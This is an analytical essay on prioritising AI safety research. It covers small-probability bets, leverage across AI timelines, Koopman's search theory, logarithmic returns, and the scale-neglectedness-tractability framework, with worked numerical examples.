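Many ordinary precautions guard against events with probabilities like these. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and because airliners can fly on their remaining engines, such failures almost never cause a fatal crash. Pilots still practise for them in simulators, and passengers would be alarmed if they didn't. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to destroy civilization, though the chance of such an impact is perhaps one in a million per century or less. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of wearing a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which does not seem fanatical even though the risk of dying is about one in a million.

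Voting is a closer parallel, because a single voter, like a single researcher, rarely decides the outcome. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. If the better government would benefit each of n people by an amount v, the expected benefit of a vote is (k/n) × n × v, or k × v, which doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. A rule against acting on probabilities below one in a million would forbid voting to change the result in any election with more than 10 million voters, however much the result mattered.

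Such a rule also leads to different conclusions depending on how a person divides up her actions. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who ignores risks below 10 in a million would never look, but if she crosses one road a day for fifty years, her chance of serious injury is about 14 percent. Similarly, 10,000 researchers who together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point have an average share of one in a million each. Someone following the rule would ignore each researcher's share while approving of the whole effort, which would be odd.

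A probability could still be too small to act on. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* bases the limit on human judgment, arguing that people who have learned to think with numbers can manage 1 in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Others have proposed fixed thresholds. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000 and Émile Borel those of around one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton sets the limit at 5 × 10^−16. By Borel's standard, the researcher with a 1 in 270,000 chance of making a difference should go ahead, but the one with a 1 in 12.5 million chance should not.

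#### A high risk of doom does not settle the matter

Whether safety research is a Pascalian bet depends on the probability that the work makes a difference. A common reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging instead uses the probability of an AI catastrophe, which many experts put at 5 or 10 percent, far too high to be Pascalian. Suppose a dam above a town has a 50 percent chance of bursting this winter, and a stranger offers to hold it up by magic in exchange for a wallet. The high chance of a flood doesn't make the magic any more likely to work. Paying the stranger is a Pascalian bet because the chance that the payment prevents a flood, p × s × m, is tiny, even though p, the chance that the dam bursts, is one half.

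The reply is stronger when applied to governments. A government can regulate AI companies, fund research on a large scale, and negotiate with other countries. If the danger is real, few people would put a government's chance of reducing it at one in a billion. For governments, a high p is therefore most of what is needed to show that p × s × m is not tiny. An individual choosing a career needs a separate argument about s and m. She might point out that only a few acquaintances separate her from a politician or the head of an AI company, and that a conversation can change a decision. That makes a very small m less plausible, but it is far from an estimate of m, because thousands of other people have the same access and not all of them want the same thing.

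#### The critics' replies

One reply is that the analogies with aviation and elections make the case for the research look stronger than it is. Engineers have records of engine failures, and political scientists have data on close elections, so their small probabilities are based on evidence. The values of s and m for AI safety are guesses that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Cancer researchers also have an advantage over safety researchers because they can judge their field's progress by the new treatments that measurably help patients each year.

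Thorstad objects to a kind of argument he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. A defender of some strong claim about the future concedes that the evidence for it is thin, assigns it a probability of 1 percent anyway, and relies on the enormous stakes to make the expected value large. Thorstad replies that anyone can argue this way. He invents a future dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time, and sees no reason to give this scenario a probability of 1 percent either. Most specific claims about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities.

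He adds that repeating the gambit compounds the discount. A defender who uses it for the level of risk, the length of the future, the size of the future population and the correct moral theory has multiplied by 1 percent four times, which leaves one part in 100 million. The most optimistic estimates of the value of the future are large enough to offset that discount, but not an unlimited series of them. The combined probability can also fall below even a very low threshold such as Monton's.

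The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticizes, answers that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He thinks a critic who demands extensive argument for a probability of 1 percent, but none for a probability of nearly zero, is treating his own starting point as neutral. Chappell also thinks a rough estimate can be better than assuming zero when nobody knows the precise figure.

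Thorstad's multiplication weakens some arguments more than others. Whether humanity will survive for a million years affects the size of the stake, so anyone who relies on 10^52 future lives has to account for it. The calculation that gave 640 lives doesn't, because it counts only people alive today. That calculation depends on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 1 in 100,000, which may be wrong. But if the estimate is ten times too high, the career still saves 64 lives in expectation, which would be hard to match in many other careers.

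A person can also accept all these numbers and still not want to spend her life on something that will almost certainly make no difference. The usual form of expected-value reasoning gives no weight to that preference.

### Leverage across AI timelines

"AI timelines" are forecasts of when AI will transform the world. Nobody knows the date, so a researcher should treat each possible date as a hypothesis and again multiply its probability by her leverage, which is the expected effect of her work if that date is correct.

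Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, divides leverage into parts. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids a takeover by AI systems, and let V be the value of the future if it does. Counting a takeover as zero, the future is worth P × V in expectation. Work that raises the chance of avoiding takeover by ΔP adds

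ΔP × V,

and work that improves the future by ΔV, for example by preventing a coup, adds

P × ΔV.

People who argue about timelines usually discuss only ΔP. They say that if AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater. MacAskill and Taylor reply that V also depends on when AI arrives, because averting a takeover achieves less if the future then goes badly for another reason.

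#### How the value of the future varies with the date

Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates by which AI systems might carry out all AI research and development without people: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimate the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, given that no takeover occurs and the earlier hurdles are cleared. Multiplying the four chances gives their estimate of V, as a fraction of the value of a nearly ideal future. Each table cell gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

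| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

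According to Forethought, the value is 1.29 times as high for 2035 as for 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 1.54 times as high by MacAskill's. If AI arrives very early, a small group is more likely to seize power during a rapid transition. If it arrives late, authoritarian governments, China's in particular, are likely to have more influence over the result. The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to nearly 0.16. Using the corrected product lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

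Taylor's estimates of V are four to five times MacAskill's for the two earlier dates, mainly because she is far more optimistic about people's values. This disagreement barely affects the choice between dates, because a factor that multiplies V equally at every date cancels out of the ratio.

The ratios are break-even points. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, someone who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if she could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she needs a reduction of 2.6 to 3.1 points.

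MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in the numbers. They describe several as guesses whose basis they cannot explain, and they say they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Before the exercise, they had expected later dates to have the higher value. They consider the quantitative result less important than the principle that V belongs in the calculation. A ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 is small compared with the uncertainty about ΔP, which could easily differ between dates by a factor of ten.

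Their practical advice depends on what a person can offer. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI arrives early, because skilled people will then be scarcer than money. Donors have more leverage around 2035, because organizations need time to absorb large sums and might by then be able to pay for AI systems that do safety research under human control. The community that MacAskill and Taylor belong to has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years of that growth would make its resources two to six times as large. Work to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided probably has the most leverage later, because P is higher then.

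#### A leverage-weighted distribution

A person can combine probability and leverage in one distribution. She should start from when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be well before or after AI reaches a given level of ability. Suppose she expects 15 percent of these decisions, weighted by importance, to fall before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. Compared with the two middle periods, she thinks her work would have three times the effect before 2029 and a third of the effect after 2036.

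| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The earliest period had the smallest share and now has the largest.

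Leverage can reverse a decision. Suppose she could spend 2027 and 2028 on a degree that would make her 40 percent more effective from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. Without leverage, working straight away scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so she should study. With leverage, working straight away scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63, so she should work. Working straight away is the better choice whenever leverage for the years before 2029 is above 1.2.

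The threefold weight is a guess, however, and a weight of 1.5 would lower the share for the years before 2029 from 44 percent to 28 percent.

### Short timelines or a broad range

There are several reasons to concentrate on early dates besides neglect (the small number of people now working on the problem). If AI arrives soon, researchers already know roughly which companies will build it, with what methods and under which governments, so they can design their work for those conditions. Concrete problems are also easier to think about than speculative ones. Early arrival is probably more dangerous, and a given amount of work usually removes more risk when there is more to remove. By the S-shaped curve above, this last point holds only while the chance of disaster is below 50%.

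The remaining argument is that work aimed at an early arrival is more likely to be useful if the forecast is wrong. Methods for controlling today's AI systems may still be useful in 2040, and the people who developed them can move on to other problems, whereas work designed for 2040 is useless if AI arrives in 2028. Researchers could therefore do the urgent work now and leave the rest until they know they have time. MacAskill and Taylor accept part of this, but they point out that some work for later dates would suffer if postponed. Someone who hopes to hold national office in 2040, for example, may have to run for local office now.

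The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for planning over a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Even forecasters known for early dates are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27 percent chance that it will arrive by then. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. A plan made only for the most likely term would therefore have about a two in three chance of being for the wrong one.

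Ord supports hedging, which to him means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He strongly recommends this to governments and academics. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone further and are betting on early arrival, although he says nobody knows how the field divides its effort.

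Betting on transformative AI arriving early means giving up projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth, which is a modest reduction for a project that could have a large effect. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, an organization whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He thinks founding it achieved thousands of times as much as his own donations would have.

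The disagreement depends on the probability that AI arrives within five years and the leverage assigned to work on that period. If Ord, who puts the probability at 20 percent, applied a threefold leverage, the next five years would have a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 for all later dates, and would deserve 43 percent of the effort. With the same leverage, someone who puts the probability at 50 percent would devote 75 percent of the effort to the next five years. Neither calculation supports ignoring the other dates, at least for a whole field. An individual often has to specialize, and may choose based on her skills rather than the forecasts.

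Ord also warns against using uncertainty as a reason to pick whichever date one prefers. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't ignore the danger just because experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. Governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear either, because by then they may have only crude responses left. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he adds that it is a mistake to choose a plan to minimize regret instead of to maximize impact.

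### Planning only for convenient worlds

Leverage can justify working on an unlikely scenario, but this argument is easily confused with a mistaken one. Suppose a researcher sees that her plan will fail unless a certain assumption is true. She reasons that if it is false everyone is doomed anyway, so she may as well take it as true. In the terms used above, she sets the probability of the assumption to 1 when she should multiply by its actual probability.

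If she does this once and remembers the probability, she may do little harm. She has placed a bet, and she can compare it with others. The trouble is that the same reasoning is available whenever she meets an unwelcome fact. Each new assumption multiplies down the probability of the world she is planning for:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If three assumptions each have a 30 percent probability, given the ones before, the probability that all three hold is 2.7 percent. For ten assumptions at 70 percent each, it is 2.8 percent, although none of them seems far-fetched on its own.

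Suppose an ambitious plan would be worth 100 units if three such assumptions all held and nothing otherwise, while a modest plan would be worth 5 units either way. If the assumptions hold, the ambitious plan is twenty times as good. But the chance that all three hold is only 2.7%, so the ambitious plan's expected value is 2.7 units, and the modest plan is nearly twice as good in expectation.

*Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning and cope* recounts that the pessimistic AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has often complained about plans that rest on doubtful assumptions, and then describes a small experiment. Three junior researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, each tried to solve a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn its rules by trying things out, but these three had to write a complete plan first and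 state how likely it was to work. Each decided the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. When the plan failed, each found another assumption and did the same again. All nine of their predictions were wrong.

If the predictions had been independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being right, nine failures in a row would happen about once in 50,000 tries. Results from three people solving puzzles designed to mislead them are weak evidence about research in general. A later group that included more experienced people did better: one participant solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability. Still, the experiment shows the error clearly. The players had no evidence for their assumptions except that they needed them, yet they gave them a 70 percent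 probability.

The mistake also has harms that the expected-value calculation leaves out. A desperate plan can do damage in worlds where its assumptions are false, especially if its author dismissed every warning because they thought the alternative was doom. It also takes people away from work that would help in the more probable worlds. If AI safety turns out to be easier than the pessimists expect, the reason will probably not be the one that someone had planned for. Researchers who have kept working on the problem as they find it will be better placed to take advantage.

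## Dividing effort when returns diminish

In the example of the three hypotheses, working on C has the highest expected value. The group in the example had only one year and could not split it, but a whole field can divide its effort and need not put all of it into C. The hundredth researcher to join a project usually adds less than the first, because the others have already tried the most promising ideas. At some point the next person would do more good working on B, or even on A.

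### Equal marginal returns

Let p be the credence in a hypothesis, v its stake and x the effort that the field devotes to it. Let f(x) be the fraction of the problem that this effort solves if the hypothesis is true, or the chance of solving it if partial solutions are worthless. With a total budget X, the field should choose its efforts to maximize

p_A·v_A·f_A(x_A) + p_B·v_B·f_B(x_B) + p_C·v_C·f_C(x_C), subject to x_A + x_B + x_C = X,

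where no effort can be negative. The product p·v is the expected stake, which is 0.7 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

The marginal return on a hypothesis is p·v·f′(x), where f′(x) is the slope of f at the current level of effort. If the marginal return is 3 on B and 5 on C, moving a small amount of effort e from B to C loses 3e and gains 5e, so the field should move it. So a division of effort can be the best one only if the marginal return has the same value, λ, for every hypothesis that gets any effort. A hypothesis should get nothing if even the first unit of effort on it would return less than λ, which is also why the best safety budget in Jones's model is sometimes zero. When every f gets flatter as effort grows, any division that meets these conditions is the best one.

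A single researcher's work is too small to change the marginal returns much. If we ignore how others might react, she should therefore put all her effort where the marginal return is now highest.

### Linear, square-root and logarithmic returns

The best division depends on the shape of f. If returns are linear, f(x) = kx, the marginal return p·v·k never falls, so all effort goes to C until researchers have completely solved its problem, and then to B.

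With logarithmic returns, f(x) = k·ln(x) plus a constant, and each doubling of effort adds the same amount. The slope is k/x, so setting the marginal return equal to λ gives

x = p·v·k/λ.

If k is the same for all three hypotheses, each should get a share proportional to its expected stake. The expected stakes add up to 3.7, so A gets 0.7/3.7, or 19 percent, B gets 27 percent and C gets 54 percent.

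The power functions f(x) = k·x^a, with a between 0 and 1, fall between these two cases. The same calculation gives shares proportional to (p·v)^(1/(1−a)). For square-root returns, a is 1/2 and the shares are proportional to the square of the expected stake.

| Returns | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Square-root | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Logarithmic | 19% | 27% | 54% |

The faster returns diminish, the more evenly the field should divide its effort. The logarithmic formula never assigns a hypothesis zero effort, because its slope becomes infinite as x approaches zero. That result should not be taken literally, because the formula also makes f negative when x is small enough.

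Logarithmic returns also make moderate mistakes cheap. If s is the best share for each hypothesis and t is the share it actually gets, the loss is the same as dividing the budget perfectly after multiplying it by

exp(−Σ s·ln(s/t)).

Splitting the effort equally among A, B and C wastes about 9 percent of the budget by this measure. Estimating C's stake at 20 when it is 40 wastes about 6 percent. But dividing effort in proportion to credence alone, with 70 percent for A and 5 percent for C, wastes about 65 percent.

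### The wartime theory of search

The US Navy faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had limited ships and aircraft to search for enemy submarines that might be in any of several regions. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide the search and later published a reworked version of results from a confidential report (Koopman, 1957). The physicist Philip Morse, who headed the Navy's operations research group, wrote in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem* (Morse, 1977) that the resulting "logarithmic rule" was the most important of the wartime formulas and that most search plans still relied on those formulas.

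The theory begins with the chance of finding something that is really there. Divide the effort x into n small pieces, each with an independent chance x/(cn) of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − x/(cn))^n, which approaches exp(−x/c) as n grows. The chance of success is therefore

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x/c).

The constant c measures difficulty. An effort of c gives a 63 percent chance of success, and an effort of 2c gives 86 percent. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, illustrates this with a person looking for a book on shelves in random order, who scans between 100 and 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, she has a 63 percent chance of finding one book among 300 in two minutes. If she kept up that rate and never looked at the same book twice, she would be certain to find it in that time, and her returns would be linear until then. Her returns diminish because she rechecks books she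 has already seen. Returns to research diminish in the same way when researchers unknowingly repeat each other's work.

Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives Koopman's rule for two regions and extends it to any number. Search theorists usually maximize the chance of finding the target, but Iida (1984) attaches a separate reward to each place where it might be, which corresponds to the stake v. The marginal return is then (p·v/c)·exp(−x/c), and setting it equal to λ gives

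x = c·ln(p·v/(cλ)) if p·v/c is greater than λ, and x = 0 otherwise.

The remaining step is to find the λ at which the efforts add up to the budget. Suppose c is 10 for all three hypotheses and the budget is 20. If all three get some effort, the condition is

10 × [ln(0.7) + ln(1) + ln(2) − 3·ln(10λ)] = 20,

which gives λ = 0.057. A gets 2.0 units, B gets 5.5 and C gets 12.5. The expected value is 1.98, compared with 1.73 if C gets all 20 units.

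| Budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 39.1 |

C should get the whole budget if it is 6.9 units or less, and A should get nothing until the budget exceeds 14.1. A small field should therefore concentrate on one hypothesis, while a large one should divide its effort among several, because by then it has solved most of C's problem. With logarithmic returns, however, the shares don't depend on the size of the budget. Morse notes that leaving the less likely regions completely unsearched is counterintuitive.

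#### A harder problem

Now suppose the problem under C is ten times as hard, so c is 100 for C and still 10 for the others. The first unit of effort on C returns only 2/100, or 0.02. Every unit in the budget of 20 can return more than that on A or B, so A gets 8.2 units, B gets 11.8 and C gets nothing. At this budget, C gets no effort once its problem is about 6.5 times as hard as the others, even though its expected stake is still the largest.

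C should get effort only once the budget exceeds 28.6 units, when the marginal returns on A and B have fallen to 0.02. Beyond that, C should get five-sixths of every additional unit, because returns on a hard problem fall slowly. With a budget of 100, it would get about 59 units. A hypothesis that deserves no effort while a field is small may therefore deserve most of the field's effort once it grows.

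#### What carries over to research

The plan is optimal only according to the planner's own credences. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, notes that the actual chance of finding a target depends on where it is and how much effort goes there. He proves that, under mild conditions, some other set of probabilities would always have led to a better plan, but a searcher can't tell which without knowing where the target is. In the division with c = 10 and a budget of 20, the field has a 71 percent chance of solving the problem if C is true, but only 18 percent if A is true, and A is by far the most likely case. Its overall chance of solving the problem that turns out to be real is 27 percent, compared with 61 percent if it spent everything on A. The plan lowers the overall chance of success to raise the chance in the case where failure would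 do the most harm.

A searcher doesn't need to know her total budget in advance. Engler reports that Koopman showed that if a search fails and more effort becomes available, the best way to use it gives each region the same total effort as if she had planned for the larger budget from the start. Each failed search of the most promising region lowers the probability that the target is there, until another region looks equally promising.

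This doesn't fully carry over to research. Failing to find a submarine in one region is evidence that it is somewhere else, but failing to solve the problem under C is usually not evidence that C is false. If researchers knew c and the solution would come all at once, the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds would stay at 1/c no matter how long they had been failing, so they should keep working on the problem with the highest p·v/c until they solve it. The exponential formula suits work that reduces a danger gradually, as in Jones's model, which has the same curve. It also suits effort that the field has to commit in advance, and searches for a specific fault in an AI system, because each failed search makes it less likely that the fault exists.

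*Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's theory to other return functions because the exponential function fits some applications badly. Engler mentions prospecting for minerals and oil as examples.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Researchers rarely know a quantity like c. Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers problems whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture. He assumes that researchers solve a problem completely once their total work reaches its difficulty, D, and achieve nothing before then. As a rough test of whether a problem is this uncertain, he suggests that D should have at most a 30 percent chance of falling between any given value and ten times that value.

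Such a person's probabilities change only gradually from one order of magnitude to the next. Cotton-Barratt approximates them by treating every order of magnitude between a lower limit D₁ and an upper limit D₂ as equally likely. The chance that researchers succeed by the time the total work reaches z is then

ln(z/D₁)/ln(D₂/D₁).

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely. Within that range, each tenfold increase in total work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. The expected returns are logarithmic even though the problem is all-or-nothing, because the researchers don't know how much work it requires.

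If they have done z units of work without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then

1/(z·ln(D₂/z)).

In the example, this chance is about 0.14 percent after 100 researcher-years and 0.02 percent after 1,000. Failure does lower the return on further work here, because it is evidence that the problem is hard. Someone with no idea of the upper limit might use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties. The chance is then α/z, where α describes the thickness of the tail. In both cases the marginal return is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done.

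#### Whole fields

A field with many separate problems can have logarithmic returns in practice as well as in expectation. Suppose that it has as many problems of difficulty 1 to 10 as of difficulty 10 to 100, and so on, and that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. Solving each group then takes about ten times as much work as the one before but yields roughly the same benefit. Returns are logarithmic in this case if researchers can tell which problems are easiest. If they cannot, and divide their effort equally among unsolved problems, returns fall more slowly. Cotton-Barratt tried this with 100 problems of equal value, each 5 percent harder than the last. When the total work went from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

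Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, compares the theory of logarithmic returns with data. If the theory holds and spending on a field grows exponentially, results should arrive at a constant rate. Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has also stayed roughly level while spending on drug research grew exponentially. In manufacturing, each doubling of output tends to lower costs by a fixed percentage, which fits the theory if companies learn in proportion to how much they produce and the effects of independent improvements multiply together.

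The evidence that returns diminish is stronger than the evidence that they follow a logarithmic curve. Drug approvals might have levelled off for other reasons, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. Rescher's result depends on which discoveries count as first-rate. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes a well-known economics paper which found that sustaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research, in areas from computer chips to crop yields. This finding is consistent with many curves besides the logarithm.

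A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. Counting contributors is a crude measure of progress, but if AI safety is a new field in this sense, the square-root row of the table above applies, and C should get 73 percent of the effort instead of 54.

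#### Where the logarithmic rule fails

The logarithmic rule assumes that people don't know how difficult a problem is, so it fails when they know something definite about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an unpredictable part and a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort. The task can't be completed with less than 1,000 units, so the chance of success is zero after the first few hundred, and doubling them doesn't help. If there is instead a slow method that is sure to work with 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that amount. The rule also fails for a field in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because most of the progress there happens at once.

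Developing a vaccine for a new disease is a familiar example of a problem with a known minimum difficulty. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing by itself, since neither sum could pay for trials, manufacture and distribution to billions of people. Increasing it from $1 billion to $2 billion might achieve a great deal. Returns increase with spending at first and diminish only later.

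When returns increase with effort, equalizing marginal returns can be a mistake. Suppose C's problem needs exactly 15 units of effort and anything less is useless, while A and B still have the exponential curve with c = 10. With a budget of 20, the logarithmic rule gives C 10.8 units, all wasted. The field should give C either 15 units or nothing, so it has to compare complete plans. Ignoring C and dividing the budget between A and B is worth at most 1.08, while giving C 15 units and dividing the other 5 between A and B is worth 2.40. If C needed 25 units, the field should give it nothing until the budget grew.

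Splitting a budget between two projects that each need an expensive laboratory or a team with several specialties may leave both too small to work. Small exploratory grants can still be worthwhile, but their value comes from showing the funder whether full funding would be well spent.

### Neglectedness and tractability

Charity evaluators and career advisers often compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. The logarithmic model leads to almost the same three factors. If B is the benefit of solving a problem, z is the total work so far and k is the constant that describes how well work pays off, the marginal return is

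k × B × 1/z.

B is the scale, 1/z is the neglectedness and k is the tractability. For the three hypotheses, B is the expected stake p·v.

In this formula, past work counts as much as new work. Suppose the field has already put 30 units into A, 8 into B and 2 into C, and now has another 20. With the same k for each, the best split of all 60 units would be about 11 for A, 16 for B and 32 for C. A already has more than that, so it should get nothing new. B and C should then total 10 and 20 units, in proportion to their expected stakes, so B gets 2 of the new units and C gets 18. If the field were starting from nothing, C would get only about 11 of the 20.

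However, neglect raises the return only when easy work remains. People may have avoided a problem because there is no useful work to do. In the vaccine example, low spending means a low marginal return.

Cotton-Barratt gives a formula for tractability as well. If P is the probability that researchers will have solved the problem by the time total work reaches y, then

k = P/ln(y/z).

Because of the logarithm, large errors in estimating difficulty have only a small effect. A problem with even odds of being solved after a ten-thousandfold increase in total work is still a quarter as tractable as one with even odds after a tenfold increase. For a quick estimate, he replaces z with current annual spending and takes B as the benefit per year, since an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward, and he assumes that other funders don't react. For nuclear fusion, with illustrative inputs of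 $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefit and even odds of success by a hundredfold increase, the formula gives 0.5 × 1,000/(5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar spent.

Logarithmic returns also suggest a limit to how much tractability can vary between problems. Tractability here means the fraction of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the work on it. If 10 percent is typical, a problem ten times as tractable would be completely solved after one doubling, and opportunities that good are rare. For a problem a tenth as tractable as the typical one, each doubling would solve 1 percent, so even a thousandfold increase in work (about ten doublings) would solve only 10 percent. Most problems that people seriously consider seem easier than that. Their tractability should therefore lie within about a hundredfold range, while their scale and neglectedness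 can vary by factors of many thousands.

Saying that one danger is a hundred times less tractable than another is therefore a strong claim, and it needs a specific reason, such as that the problem is probably impossible to solve, that nobody has a plan for attacking it, or that returns are far from logarithmic. Teleportation, for example, is probably impossible, and nobody has a plan for achieving it. Some critics of AI safety research, and some pessimists within the field, think that no promising approach to the main problem exists. If they are right, the hundredfold limit does not apply.

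The limit also rests on a judgment about what a thousandfold increase in work could achieve, which is little guide to a problem that almost nobody works on, where doubling the effort may mean hiring a second person. Even if the limit is right, a hundredfold range is wide compared with many differences in expected stakes. C's expected stake is only about three times A's, so a difference in tractability well within the range could reverse their order. Scale and neglectedness alone can determine the order of two problems only when they differ by much more than a factor of a hundred.

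### Work for early and late dates

The logarithmic model can also put a number on the extra leverage that neglect gives to work for early AI timelines. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work for the case in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years (that is, by about 2035) with work for the case in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. With logarithmic returns, the value of soon-focused work relative to later-focused work is

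(p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (r_later/r_soon).

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be when people need it, and r is the total work done by then. Colleagues at his institute gave him estimates of the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work is worth about three times as much if aimed at early arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

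This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore tries the opposite assumption, that increasing the work done so far by 1 percent keeps the total 1 percent higher forever, because research attracts more researchers. The date then no longer matters, and the ratio becomes

(p_soon/p_later) × (h_later/h_soon),

where h is the work that people have already done on each case. With a median estimate of 3 for the second ratio, the result is 0.66, which favours the later case. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models. Work for the later case should then aim mainly at attracting people to the field, while work for the early case has to address the problem directly.

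#### How growth affects the comparison

In the first model, growth in the field strengthens the case for direct work aimed at an early arrival of AI. This runs against the objection that today's researchers should prepare for a future field that will have far more people and money and do most of the useful work. Suppose AI will arrive in either 10 or 30 years, today's work is equally relevant to both cases, and the total work on each case is the same now and grows at a steady rate. The table shows the credence in the early date above which direct work should aim at it.

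| Annual growth in total work | Total after 30 years relative to 10 | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 13% |
| 25% | 87 | 1.1% |

A unit of today's work adds less in the later case if more help will arrive by then, and none of that help can reach the early case. This holds only if the field would grow regardless of today's work. If the effect of each unit of work done now grows at the same rate as the field, as in the second model, the break-even credence is 50 percent at every growth rate. If the field grows by 10 percent a year and the effect of a unit of work grows by 5 percent, the break-even credence is 28 percent. The choice therefore depends on how much of the field's growth is due to the work itself, which nobody has measured.

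The result also depends on the return curve, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. With square-root returns, a tenfold difference in total work changes the marginal return by a factor of only about 3.2, and the first model's ratio falls from 3.3 to about 1.0. With linear returns it falls to 0.33. The estimates behind the ratio also varied widely. Combining the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The medians come from at most eight people at one institute, so they are a weak basis for choosing a side.

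One of those medians is clearly out of date. A ratio of 0.22 means the early case has a probability of about 18 percent, but Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, only three years after the early period ends. If the probability of the early case is 45 percent, the ratio is about 0.8. With the other estimates unchanged, the first model then gives 12 and the second gives 2.5, so both favour work for early arrival. The other estimates have probably changed too, since far more people now work on the safety of systems that companies are already building, which lowers the value of each additional person.

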